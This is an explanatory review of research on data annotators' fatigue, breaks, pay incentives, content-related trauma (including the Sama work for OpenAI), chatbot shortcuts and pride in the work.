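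A better order improved speed but not accuracy, which was about 85% in all three groups. People who worked one image at a time gave 15% more correct answers per minute than the random group. They may have been faster because they were more motivated, but they also had to take in each picture only once, while the random group kept returning to pictures they had half forgotten. The difference in boredom was not quite statistically significant, and nobody was very bored. The workers were experienced and were paid $9.15 for about an hour, including the training and a questionnaire. They might have reported more boredom after three weeks of working on car advertisements.

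People who found the task more varied also felt freer and more motivated, and those who felt more motivated were less bored. But everyone answered these questions in one questionnaire at the end, and somebody in a good mood might have answered all of them cheerfully. The pattern therefore can't prove that variety made people feel freer, more motivated or less bored.

In *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) had volunteers and other crowd workers judge Icelandic blog comments for one quality at a time, such as sarcasm or politeness, to reduce what they call "task switching fatigue". They didn't test this design against mixed tasks.

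A client can collect unbiased data in an order that annotators find tolerable. Each annotator can answer one question for all the images before moving to the next, with the images reshuffled for each question. The client can also start annotators on different questions, so that no question always comes last, when people are most tired.

### Short breaks keep people working

An annotator on a piece rate earns nothing during breaks. If she makes $15 an hour, a five-minute break costs her $1.25, so she may keep working when she would rather stop.

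*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a 2013 experiment on Mechanical Turk, interrupted long batches of paid tasks with an occasional comic or short game. The researchers adjusted the pay so that nobody lost money because of the breaks. When people rated Wikipedia articles, both the comics and the games kept more of them working, with over 20% more still there halfway through than in a comparison group without breaks. In a second task, merging database entries about the same thing, the comics still helped, but the games made little difference.

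*And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) reported that giving people diversions during their work kept them working for longer without changing the quality of what they did. So breaks seem to make the job more bearable, and a client gets more labels from the same people.

It is unclear whether the comics relieved fatigue or boredom, because a comic gives the annotator both a rest from rating articles and something different to look at. Researchers could compare comics with a blank screen shown for the same length of time. If the blank screen worked just as well, rest would be the more likely explanation.

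Offering a break may help even when nobody takes it. In a bachelor's thesis, *Conversation Workflows with Micro-breaks in Conversational Crowdsourcing*, van der Veeken (2021) offered breaks to workers who received their tasks through a chat window. No one took a break, but engagement and the quality of the work rose slightly. Perhaps the workers liked being asked, or the improvement was chance. They also said that they usually took fewer breaks than they wanted.

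### Software that gives tired annotators less work

Some researchers want software to detect when an annotator is getting tired and label more of the items itself. This builds on a method called learning to defer, in which an AI model compares its own chance of being right with a person's. Suppose the model estimates a 93% chance that a photo shows a deer. The photo goes to the annotator if she gets 96% of such photos right, but the model labels it if fatigue has lowered her accuracy to 90%. Most earlier systems treated a person's accuracy as constant.

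In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) tested a system that splits labelling with a person and allows for changes in that person's accuracy over time. They used records of people who had each sorted 200 small photos into ten categories, such as cats and ships. They plotted the accuracy of three of these people over the session and created simulated annotators whose accuracy followed the same curves. The system learned when each annotator was likely to do badly and labelled more photos itself at those times. The final labels were 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than those from a system that didn't account for time. The biggest gain, from 90.4% to 93.8%, was with a simulated annotator whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session.

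Mou and colleagues also replaced the simulated answers with the three people's real ones, and one version of the system achieved similar gains of 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest could have been due to chance. But the accuracy curves came from those same answers, so if someone happened to make several mistakes near the end, the curve used to assign their work already reflected them. A better test would draw the curve from one session and use it to assign work in a later one.

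The records are weak evidence of fatigue. Mou and colleagues identify nine people who passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. The full dataset covers more than 2,500 people, and someone whose true accuracy stays at 90% will, by luck alone, do that much worse on her second hundred photos about once in 150 sessions. So at least a few of the nine may not have been tired.

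Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, invented the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. Their simulated annotator improves during a short warm-up and then declines:

accuracy = lowest + (highest − lowest) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

Here n is the number of items she has done, m is the number at which her accuracy has fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level, and k sets how steep the fall is. In one of their examples, the session has 200 items, the highest accuracy is 100%, the lowest is 70%, m is 75 and k is 0.1. She is right 85% of the time after 75 items and about 72% after 100.

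Their system learns to save the annotator for difficult items while she is fresh. It was more accurate than four existing methods on all four sets of images, whatever share of the work the AI did. But the simulation's assumptions guarantee that tiredness matters. On one set, the simulated annotator's accuracy could fall to between 40% and 50%, while the AI model alone got 65% right. The simulation also leaves out recovery during a session. An annotator who sits out 50 items comes back just as tired, so the system could never learn that a break would help.

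*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, a master's thesis (Mortágua, 2025), describes a system that assigns each item to one of 30 simulated annotators based on past accuracy, mood and recent workload. Mortágua found no measurement of how much fatigue harms labelling, so the thesis tries two guesses, with each level of fatigue lowering an annotator's accuracy by either 2% or 4%. An annotator reaches the first level after 50 items and another after every 20 more.

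Annotators labelled 37% more items correctly with the 2% guess than when the system considered only past accuracy, and 42% more with the 4% guess. The accuracy of the AI models trained on the labels rose much less, by 2.5% and 3.7%.

Much of this gain probably comes from a weakness in the method Mortágua compared it with. A system that always prefers the annotators with the best records will keep sending work to the same few people until they are exhausted. Fatigue in the simulation depends on the work done over at most two consecutive periods, which contain 408 items. One annotator who labelled them all would reach fatigue level 18, but if all 30 annotators took turns, each would label about 14 and none would reach level one. Using a rota would also take much less effort than asking everyone about their mood.

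All three systems improved accuracy, at least in simulations, but none of the studies measured whether people worked faster or felt better. A real annotator might not welcome the help. If she is paid per item, a system that gives her fewer items when she is tired also cuts her pay. The system also needs a running record of her mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individuals, and recommend using them only to decide who labels an item.

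### The OpenAI work at Sama

The content of a task can also distress annotators, and rest, variety and better scheduling do little to change it. The best-known case involves staff in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI through Sama.

TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI wanted to build a filter that could recognise descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so that ChatGPT would be less likely to produce them. To train the filter, about three dozen workers read and labelled many such descriptions. They worked in three teams, one for each subject.

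Workers told TIME that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, each ranging from about 100 words to more than 1,000. Sama said the number was 70. A worker would have less than three minutes per passage at 200 a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70.

All four of the workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One described recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse. This is testimony from four people, without a clinical assessment or any record of their health before they started, and it can't establish how many of their colleagues had similar problems. But it would be odd to dismiss it, since the material was horrific by design and the workers had to read it closely enough to classify it.

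Sama and its workers also disagreed about counselling. The company said that staff could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in a group. Workers said that sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive, and two said they could only get group sessions. One said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual counselling. Both accounts could be partly true, because counselling may have been available to workers who had too little time to use it. At 200 passages a shift, an hour with a therapist would put a worker 22 passages behind.

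OpenAI told TIME that it took the mental health of its contractors' staff seriously. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit material and let people refuse the work without penalty. It also said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Like Meta, OpenAI placed responsibility on its contractor, though it had decided what Sama's staff would read.

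Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Sama had also begun collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of which were illegal under American law. OpenAI said it had never meant to collect the illegal ones and blamed a miscommunication.

### Measured symptoms

The medical evidence is stronger for a different group of Sama's former staff, the Facebook moderators who are suing Sama and Meta. Ian Kanyanya, who ran mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of them. According to the Guardian, which saw the court filings in December 2024, 81% had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), mostly at least a year after they had left the job, when ordinary tiredness would have long passed.

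A clinician's assessment is better evidence than an interview with a journalist, but these results have limits too. The 144 people volunteered for the assessment and were seeking compensation. Nobody had tested them when they were hired, and there was no comparison group. They watched videos of violence as well as reading text, so the 81% figure may not hold for the team that worked for OpenAI.

Sama could have produced much better evidence. It employed people who labelled street scenes and people who moderated content such as beheadings, often from similar backgrounds and in the same city. If it had given both groups the same questionnaire when they started and again six months later, it would have had a fair idea of how much harm came from the content and how much from night shifts, low pay or life in Nairobi.

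Meta wouldn't comment on the medical reports because of the lawsuit. It told reporters that its contracts required counselling, training, round-the-clock support on site and access to private health care. It also said that reviewers could blur images, mute the sound or view material in black and white. These tools may well help people who review video, but people who label text still have to read a description of a rape to label it.

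For *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), Spence, Bifulco and colleagues surveyed moderators who were not selected through a lawsuit. The more often moderators saw distressing material, the more psychological distress they reported, though the link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. The survey was done only once, so it can't rule out that distressed people remember more of what they saw. But if supportive colleagues do protect moderators, a contractor who reads the same material alone at home is worse off than someone in an office.

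### Newer accounts

AI companions have created another kind of upsetting work. Koebler's article on the Data Labelers Association describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography. He then went to a second job, exchanging intimate messages with strangers as various invented people. He suspected his messages were helping train AI companions, or that the strangers believed they were already talking to one. He reported insomnia, PTSD and sexual difficulties.

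Asia now campaigns for better conditions. His is also one person's account and covers two jobs together, so we can't tell from it which job harmed him. The second job requires a broader definition of distress, because moderators are distressed by material other people made, while Asia had to write much of the material himself and use it to deceive a lonely person. Blurring, filters and limits on how many disturbing items a worker sees don't help with that kind of work.

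Some workers in the United States have come across disturbing material without agreeing to it. Rachael Sawyer, who rated Google's AI through GlobalLogic, told the Guardian in 2025 that she had expected to write and edit but ended up checking violent and sexual text generated by the AI. She said nobody had warned her, she developed anxiety and panic attacks, and she got no mental health support. Respondents to the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity also mentioned a lack of mental health benefits. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, whose ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work.

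Warning Sawyer before she accepted the job would have cost GlobalLogic almost nothing. Some applicants would have turned the job down, and others would have said they could read about violence but not about children. Counselling costs much more, and workers like her would have received it only after reading the text.

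## How pay and instructions affect effort

A client who receives 1,000 labelled street images can't see how carefully the annotator looked at any of them, and if most of the streets are empty, even careless labels will mostly be right. Economists use the term hidden action for situations like this, where one person pays another for work that depends on effort the payer can't observe. Software can record how long an annotator had an image open, but not whether she was looking at it.

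### When guessing pays better

Suppose an annotator earns 5 cents an image and submits images in batches of 100, so a batch is worth $5. If she looks carefully, she finishes three batches an hour and gets 98% of the images right. If she guesses after a glance, she finishes nine batches an hour and gets 80% right. The client hides a few images with known answers in each batch, and refuses to pay for the batch if she makes too many mistakes on them. On average, she earns this much an hour:

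| Images checked per batch | Mistakes allowed | Looking carefully | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $15.00 | $45.00 |
| 3 | None | $14.12 | $23.04 |
| 6 | None | $13.29 | $11.80 |
| 12 | One | $14.65 | $12.37 |

With three checks per batch, guessing pays about $9 an hour more than careful work. With six, careful work pays better, because a guesser gets all six right only 26% of the time. But the careful annotator also loses the pay for 11% of her batches because of honest mistakes. If the client checks twelve images, it can allow one mistake, and she earns nearly her full $15 an hour. More checking can therefore help honest annotators, although the client needs twice as many known answers.

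Withholding pay only for mislabeled images wouldn't be enough. Even if the client checked all 100, a guesser would still earn 80% of $45, or $36 an hour.

Most annotators aren't this calculating. Some would be ashamed to guess, and others worry about losing their account, which is worth far more than one batch. A salaried office employee earns the same whether or not she guesses, but if her target is too high, guessing may be the only way to leave on time.

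*Quality Assured* (2024) points out that clients on Mechanical Turk had to check labels themselves, unlike clients of annotation firms. Hidden checks may also become less effective over time, because a worker who recognises a test image could warn others. *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a tutorial for researchers, describes evidence that platform workers talk to each other a great deal.

Managers can mistake unclear instructions for careless work, and they can also overlook the effect of low pay. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) argue in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* that an annotator who seems unmotivated may be careless, poorly paid or both.

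### Clear rules and a bonus

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested the effects of instructions and pay in the same experiment. They recruited 307 people in Europe and North America through Prolific, about a quarter of whom had annotated data before. Everyone saw the same 100 photographs of building entrances, in random order, and decided whether each entrance was free of barriers for a person in a wheelchair.

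Laux and colleagues randomly gave each person one of three instructions. The vague one required only that wheelchair users be able to get in without help. The partial rules allowed no steps, apart from a small doorstep where necessary, and required any ramp to be safe and easy to use. The full rules also limited the doorstep to a height of 2 cm, judged by eye, and required any ramp to have a handrail.

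They also randomly offered some people in each instruction group a £3 bonus on top of base pay of £6 an hour. Those people got the bonus if at least eight of ten answers, picked at random from their work, were right. The three instructions, each with or without the bonus offer, made six groups.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per image | Labour cost per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | 75% | 2.57 | $3.50 |
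| Partial rules | 77% | Similar to full rules | Similar to full rules |
| Full rules | 85.5% | 2.95 | $4.00 |
| Full rules with bonus | 87% | 3.4 | $7.10 |
| All instructions, no bonus | 78.2% | 2.5 | $3.50 |
| All instructions, with bonus | 80.1% | 3.15 | $6.60 |

The first three rows combine people with and without the bonus, but the costs in those rows exclude the bonus. The costs follow Laux and colleagues' method, which assumes pay of $5 an hour, or $7.50 with the bonus.

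By these figures, better instructions cost much less per additional correct label than the bonus does. Replacing the vague instruction with full rules produces 105 more correct labels per 1,000 images for about 50 cents, or half a cent each. If about half of the people with full rules were offered the bonus, those not offered it must have got about 84% right. On that assumption, the bonus produced about 30 more correct labels per 1,000 images for a little over $3, or 10 cents each.

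Even 10 cents is probably an underestimate. Laux and colleagues treat the bonus as a 50% rise in hourly pay, but people spent an average of 4.68 minutes on the 100 images, so the £3 bonus works out at about £38 an hour. (If the base pay was a flat £6 for the whole study, as they state in one passage, £3 would be 50% extra.) They acknowledge that a smaller bonus might work as well. The calculation also leaves out the cost of writing the rules, but a client pays that only once, however many images it has.

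#### Why the bonus needed the rules

The bonus made a statistically significant difference to accuracy only for people with the full rules. People with the vague instruction didn't even take longer when they could earn it. This makes sense because looking longer might not have helped them. Someone who sees a ramp with no handrail may reasonably think that a wheelchair user could get up it, and she could study the picture for a minute without discovering that the researchers disagree.

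The results for different entrances fit this explanation. People with the vague instruction correctly recognised only 60% of the entrances that had barriers, while those with full rules recognised 76%. Everyone did well on entrances without barriers. Even people with the vague instruction and no bonus got 86% right.

Most of the 10-point gain probably came from knowing what the researchers wanted, and little of it from trying harder. One of the researchers had labelled the entrances using the full rules, so people with the vague instruction were judged by criteria they had never seen. Laux and colleagues reply that they based the rules on German building standards, and that people who had the rules still made plenty of mistakes. The comparison is still useful to a client, who also has a definition in mind and can choose whether to explain it.

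The bonus seemed to make people try harder, since those who could earn it took 26% longer per image. Laux and colleagues think the bonus improved accuracy by slowing people down. But in their statistical model, someone who takes 20% longer is only about 0.7 percentage points more accurate, so slowing down can't help much.

Annotators also rated the full rules as more helpful than the vague instruction, and had trouble with 22% fewer images. The rules improved accuracy more than a university degree (2.7 points) or previous annotation experience (1.6 points, which could be chance). A later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux et al., 2025), argues that AI developers therefore have a financial reason to improve annotators' working conditions. The experiment supports this well for instructions, but only weakly for pay.

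### From five minutes to a working week

At the pace of this experiment, an annotator would label about 10,000 entrances in an eight-hour day. She would get tired or bored long before the end of it, but nobody in the experiment worked long enough for that to happen.

People got faster and a little more accurate as they went on. Those with full rules stayed slower than those with the vague instruction, but the gap in time per image narrowed. Over a week, annotators might memorize the rules and apply them in almost no extra time. Those with a vague instruction might settle on their own rule, such as "any ramp will do", and mislabel the same kind of entrance thousands of times.

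A £3 bonus for five minutes' work is also a pleasant surprise, and no client could afford to keep paying at that rate all week. If the bonus were smaller and paid weekly, someone who did badly on Monday and Tuesday might decide she had already lost it and stop trying.

Rules also change during long projects, as they did for the Indian team whose client suddenly wanted dry grass separated from gravel. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* advises clients to number each version of the instructions and record which one the annotator used for each task. Otherwise they may penalise her for following a rule that changed later.

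Longer instructions are not always clearer. Researchers studying medical image labelling found that adding example pictures improved the labels, while adding only more text had no effect or made them worse. An annotator with 40 pages of rules may stop consulting them, even if the client pays her well.

### More work or better work?

Two older experiments on Mechanical Turk seem to disagree about whether higher pay improves quality. In one of them, Mason and Watts (2009) found that workers paid more per task did more tasks, but did not do them any better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better treated than anyone else. The payment method mattered more than the amount. Paying for a set quota of work produced better results for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

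Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that more money could improve quality. They had 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned a base of 50 cents. After accepting the task, a third learned that they would get another $1 regardless of how they did. Another third would get the extra $1 only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

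On Mechanical Turk's usual terms, which let a client refuse to pay for poor work, workers in both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes than those with no extra money. Only about half of the workers offered the conditional bonus earned it, so the researchers spent an average of 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 when everybody got the extra dollar.

#### Why the results differ

Ho and colleagues explain the disagreement by what workers think they have to do to get paid. A proofreader who doesn't know how many mistakes she has to find has more to lose when the task pays $1.50 than when it pays 50 cents, so she reads more carefully. In the experiment by Mason and Watts, the instructions may have given workers a good idea of what would be acceptable, so higher pay would have encouraged them to do more tasks without improving their work on each one.

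Ho and colleagues put this into a simple model. A worker chooses the quality that gives her the highest value of:

(base pay × chance of acceptance) + (bonus × chance of earning it) − cost of the effort

She estimates both chances herself, and both rise with quality. Doing the task can count as a benefit if she enjoys it, so the model allows for intrinsic motivation.

In one experiment, some workers were promised the base pay if they found even one mistake. When no extra money was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the promise. This is good evidence that people normally work partly out of fear that their work will be rejected.

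Fear can't easily explain the whole effect of the extra pay. Even among workers with this promise, those who got an unconditional extra dollar found about 1.5 more mistakes than those who didn't, a figure calculated from the differences that Ho and colleagues report. These workers may have doubted the promise, or wanted to give good value for generous pay. Ho and colleagues doubt that gratitude matters, because in another experiment a surprise dollar worked no better than one announced in advance. But people can also be grateful for good pay they expected.

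#### Which tasks respond to a bonus

In one experiment, workers compared 20 pairs of pictures and said whether each pair was identical. They did better with higher base pay, and better still with a bonus for getting 80% right. Bonuses had little effect on two other tasks. Workers who copied out handwriting got about 95% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. Those who transcribed short clips of heavily accented speech got only 75% of the words right, but a bonus didn't help them. Presumably, the offer of an extra dollar couldn't help them make out words they still didn't understand after a few attempts.

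Ho and colleagues suggest that bonuses work when extra effort leads to better results. In proofreading, workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent, while in transcription extra time made no clear difference. They recommend that clients first try a task on a few people at fixed pay and see whether those who take longer do better. This test is cheap but imperfect, because slow workers may be slow for other reasons.

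The size of the bonus also matters. A 5-cent bonus had little effect on the proofreaders, but they found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. This helps explain why an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues saw little benefit from a bonus of 3 cents on top of 30 cents. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) found that the size of the bonus alone didn't affect quality. But every group was offered a bonus of at least four times the base pay, so even the smallest may have been enough to improve the work. Quality and effort did change when the study changed the bonus between two similar tasks.

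Targets can be too high or badly worded. Workers who had to find every mistake that the others found to earn a bonus did no better than those without a bonus, perhaps because some gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of them, although there were 20 mistakes and so the two targets were the same. The workers with the 25% target didn't know the total, so they may have found extra mistakes to be sure of reaching it.

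### Newer tests

A much larger experiment found no benefit from a bonus. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person checked ten tables for £1.95. Half could also earn 75p for being among the most accurate 10%, but the people offered this bonus did no better than the rest.

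A typical participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning 75p, which is worth 7.5p, or about 4% of her pay. She couldn't know how well she had to do to win it. The bonus in Laux and colleagues' experiment was four times as large, and anyone who reached a fixed standard got it.

The task also required knowledge that a bonus couldn't provide. People caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Time spent on the task barely correlated with accuracy, so anyone using the test that Ho and colleagues recommend would have predicted that a bonus wouldn't help much. Beck and colleagues add that most people may already have been doing their best.

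| Task | Did slower workers do better? | Did a bonus improve quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes (Ho and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if large enough |
| Comparing pictures (Ho and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Copying handwriting (Ho and colleagues) | No | Hardly |
| Transcribing accented speech (Ho and colleagues) | No | No |
| Judging entrances (Laux and colleagues) | Slightly | Slightly, with full rules |
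| Checking emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | Hardly | No |

These results are more consistent than they seem. A bonus helps if it is big enough to notice, the annotator thinks she can earn it, and looking harder would help her label correctly. Looking harder probably helps when she draws boxes around pedestrians, since she may notice a child behind a van. It probably doesn't help with a tweet in slang she doesn't know, unless she uses the extra time to look the slang up.

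A client can also set how long people look at each image, instead of paying them to give it more attention. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, limited viewing time in an image classification task. Accuracy fell only slightly as the limit got shorter, and combining several people's answers still worked well for filtering out difficult pictures. Hourly pay was also easier to predict because everyone took a similar time. This method should suit pictures that most people recognise at once, but it would work badly for tasks that need a careful search, such as checking for missing handrails.

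### Can pay make people care less?

The pay experiments mostly ask whether money adds effort. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, worry that over time it can take effort away. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People produce better data when they find a task worthwhile in itself.
2. When a reward becomes the main reason for doing the task, their own interest in it weakens.
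3. Clients then add more rewards and tighter checks to keep quality up, which weakens interest further.
4. People who work only for the reward take any shortcut that the checks miss.
5. So data collection that relies mainly on financial incentives produces worse data over time.

Santy and colleagues support the first premise by pointing to Wikipedia and open-source software, where unpaid contributors do excellent work. But those contributors choose what to work on. Someone who loves railways may happily correct articles about them for years, while few people would volunteer to draw boxes around 100,000 pedestrians in images.

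A 1973 experiment studied preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Some expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise, and some got nothing. Afterwards, the children who had expected a reward spent less of their free time drawing than the others. Judges also rated their pictures as slightly worse.

The children's situation wasn't much like annotation. They had an interest to lose, whereas someone labeling her two hundredth shop entrance may have none. The clearest result was also about what the children did after the rewards stopped, which matters to Wikipedia but hardly to an annotation firm, whose staff wouldn't work without pay anyway. According to Laux and colleagues, reviews that combine many studies agree that financial incentives improve performance on dull tasks, and disagree only about interesting ones.

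Santy and colleagues offer no measurements from annotation for the third and fourth premises. In the pay experiments, bonuses sometimes failed to improve quality but never clearly made annotators' work worse. Ho and colleagues do mention a study in which students did worse on IQ questions when paid very little than when paid nothing. But the pay experiments on annotation were all short, and an effect that builds up over months wouldn't appear in a ten-minute task.

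The argument is more plausible for work that people already enjoy, as a linguist might enjoy finding a chatbot's translation errors. If her platform starts paying her for each error, she may start looking for easy ones. A client could test this by giving half of its experts a bonus for each approved rubric for a month, then comparing the two groups' work in the month after the bonus ends. If the bonus group then did worse than before the bonus began, and the other group did not, Santy and colleagues would have evidence from annotation itself.

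#### Nobody can live on interest

Many annotators need the money, in the United States as well as in Egypt, and a more absorbing task wouldn't help them pay their bills. CWA and TechEquity found that only 23% of the American workers they surveyed had health insurance through their employer.

Santy and colleagues would like to collect more data through games, such as one from 2004 whose players produced millions of image labels for fun, though they know of no such game that has lasted in machine learning. They don't want people to work for nothing, but to protect players' enjoyment, they suggest recognising contributors afterwards instead of promising them a reward. That could work for people who have another job, but not for those who need the income, because they can't rely on a reward they haven't been promised.

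However, how much an annotator earns is separate from how closely her pay depends on each label. A secure hourly wage lets her take another look at an image without losing money. If Santy and colleagues are right about motivation, clients have a reason to use fewer piece rates and less surveillance, but not to pay less.

### Chatbots as a shortcut

For an annotator on a piece rate, a chatbot is a much better shortcut than guessing. In the street image example, suppose a chatbot lets her finish nine batches an hour and get 97% of the images right. Even with six checks per batch, she would earn about $37 an hour, compared with $13.29 for looking carefully herself. The checks catch wrong answers, and most of her answers would be right.

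If the client only wants correct labels, annotators who use a chatbot may do little harm beyond the wasted money. They do much more harm when the client wants people's opinions, such as which of two answers is better, because the client learns the chatbot's preferences instead and may train its next model on them. Comparing annotators' answers won't reveal the problem, because people who use the same chatbot will tend to agree.

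The 2023 Swiss estimate that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models came from a single task, summarising the abstracts of research papers. A chatbot could already do that in seconds, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people used AI to draw boxes at the time. Nobody can repeat the measurement on Mechanical Turk now that it has closed. In 2025, Santy and colleagues still relied on research from 2023 for their claim that workers use chatbots to finish faster.

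The share could be higher today because models can do many more kinds of task, or lower where platforms look for pasted text and close accounts. Researchers could get a current figure by giving the same tasks to people on a platform and to people in a supervised room without a chatbot, then comparing the two groups' wording, speed and mistakes. They would have to test writing, ranking and image labelling separately, because a chatbot saves far more time on some tasks than on others.

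Annotators may use a chatbot without meaning to cheat. Zhu and Rzeszotarski imagine a client who asks only for text that would "represent a good output from a chatbot". An annotator might sensibly copy one from ChatGPT. Santy and colleagues think AI can be a useful aid, for example for correcting grammar, and object mainly to people handing over the whole task without checking the result.

A client can prevent misunderstandings by saying which uses of chatbots it allows and why. An annotator who knows that the client wants her own opinion, even if it is clumsily written, has less reason to let a chatbot improve it. But if she earns 50 cents for a paragraph that takes ten minutes to write and one minute to generate, writing it herself cuts her pay from $30 an hour to $3.

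## Pride and the meaning of the work

An annotator who zooms in to fix an edge that nobody will check may be proud of her work or believe that it matters.

### Five annotators and a vending machine

Pride is the pleasure people take in something they see as their own achievement. An annotator can be proud of her skill or of having contributed to AI. Task meaning is her belief that the work serves a worthwhile purpose. Recognition is other people noticing and valuing what she has done. Hope of advancement is the expectation that this job will lead to a better one.

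An annotator can have any of these without the rest. At an imaginary firm that labels pictures of drinks cans for an automated vending machine, Asha can outline a crushed can in four seconds and is proud of her skill. But she thinks the machine is silly, has never been praised, and expects to have the same job in two years. Bala knows he is slow, but he likes having helped to build an AI, even one that sells drinks. Chitra labels tumours for another client and believes the labels could save lives, but she feels no pride in her part because she started yesterday and anyone could do it. Dev gets an email every Friday praising labels that he considers pointless and slightly sloppy. Esha cares about none of this and is waiting to become a checker in June.

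All five might tick "satisfied" on a questionnaire, but different things would make them leave. Esha would leave if somebody else got the promotion, and Chitra might leave if the firm moved her to labeling drinks cans.

### Proud and bored at the same time

Most of the 25 annotators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed in India felt fairly positive about annotation and took great pride in it, mainly because it contributed to AI. One said of AI systems, "Without data they don't work." Another reasoned that if his labels were wrong, the machine would make wrong predictions and the car would be defective, so he had to aim for no errors.

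Some also valued their own skill. The annotator who spent two weeks working out keyboard shortcuts told the story proudly. Another had learned to look through a whole folder of images before labelling any, and then to scan each image from one side to the other, because he made fewer mistakes that way. His training hadn't covered this. Working for an annotation firm also carried some social prestige.

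Other annotators were less impressed with the work. One said a sixth-grader could do it with some training, and another described it as "No changes, each and every single day". Some had expected to join a glamorous industry and were let down by how tedious their days were.

Some of the people who complained about the work also enjoyed it or took pride in it. The woman who complained that nothing ever changed loved labelling videos with snow in them. The man whose team had to separate dry grass from gravel objected, and his superiors put this down to laziness. He also said he was proud of supplying the data that AI needs.

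These feelings can coexist because they are about different things. An annotator can be proud that the boxes she drew will help a car brake for a child, find the nine-hundredth box dull, and resent the advertisement that led her to expect programming. Pride may also make some disappointments worse. Someone who didn't care how a self-driving car used his labels would hardly have noticed that the dry grass was behind a fence, let alone minded when nobody listened.

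Wang and colleagues don't report how many annotators were proud, bored or disillusioned. The interviewers worked for Google, so some annotators may have wanted to show enthusiasm for AI. But annotators also told them about unpaid overtime and unrealistic targets, so politeness probably doesn't explain all of the pride.

The interviews can't show whether proud annotators label more carefully. To find out, researchers would have to change how annotators see the work and then measure how carefully they label.

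### An experiment with tumour cells

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 2,471 workers, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India. The workers saw what looked like an ordinary image-labelling task and didn't know they were in an experiment. Each image contained 90 cells, and workers had to click as close as possible to the centre of each one, which took about five minutes per image.

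Chandler and Kapelner randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. They thanked the first group for helping and explained that cancer researchers had more images than they could label by themselves. These workers heard words such as "tumour" and "cells" 16 times before they labelled anything. The second group got the same practical instructions, but these called the cells "objects of interest" and didn't say what the labels were for. The third group wasn't told what the labels were for either, and learned that the researchers would discard them. These workers had a chance to leave, and had to confirm in a quiz that they understood.

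Everyone had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz, both unpaid, before starting. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, and could then continue at 2 cents an image for as long as they wanted.

| | Tumour purpose | No purpose given | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
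| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average images, among those who labelled any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Cells marked within 5 pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within 2 pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |
| How meaningful the task felt (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

Workers were more likely to start when they heard the tumour story, and it led them to label more images. Counting those who dropped out, they labelled about 5.7 images each, compared with 4.7 for workers who heard no purpose, an increase of 23%. The story did not clearly make them more accurate. Similarly, when Mason and Watts raised pay on Mechanical Turk, workers did more tasks but did not do them any better.

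Discarding the labels had nearly the opposite effect. It made people less careful but made no clear difference to how many images they labelled. The averages in the table give every worker equal weight. When Chandler and Kapelner gave every image equal weight instead, the discarded group's accuracy at 2 pixels was 7.2 percentage points below that of the group given no purpose, about twice the gap in the table. So the people in the discarded group who labelled the most images were probably also the least careful.

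#### Did the discarded group find the work pointless?

People who were warned that their work would be discarded rated the task about as meaningful as people who were told no purpose, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that people work carelessly when their work has no point. Chandler and Kapelner acknowledge that the warning may not have worked as they intended. However, only people who finished the task rated it, and those who found it most pointless may have left.

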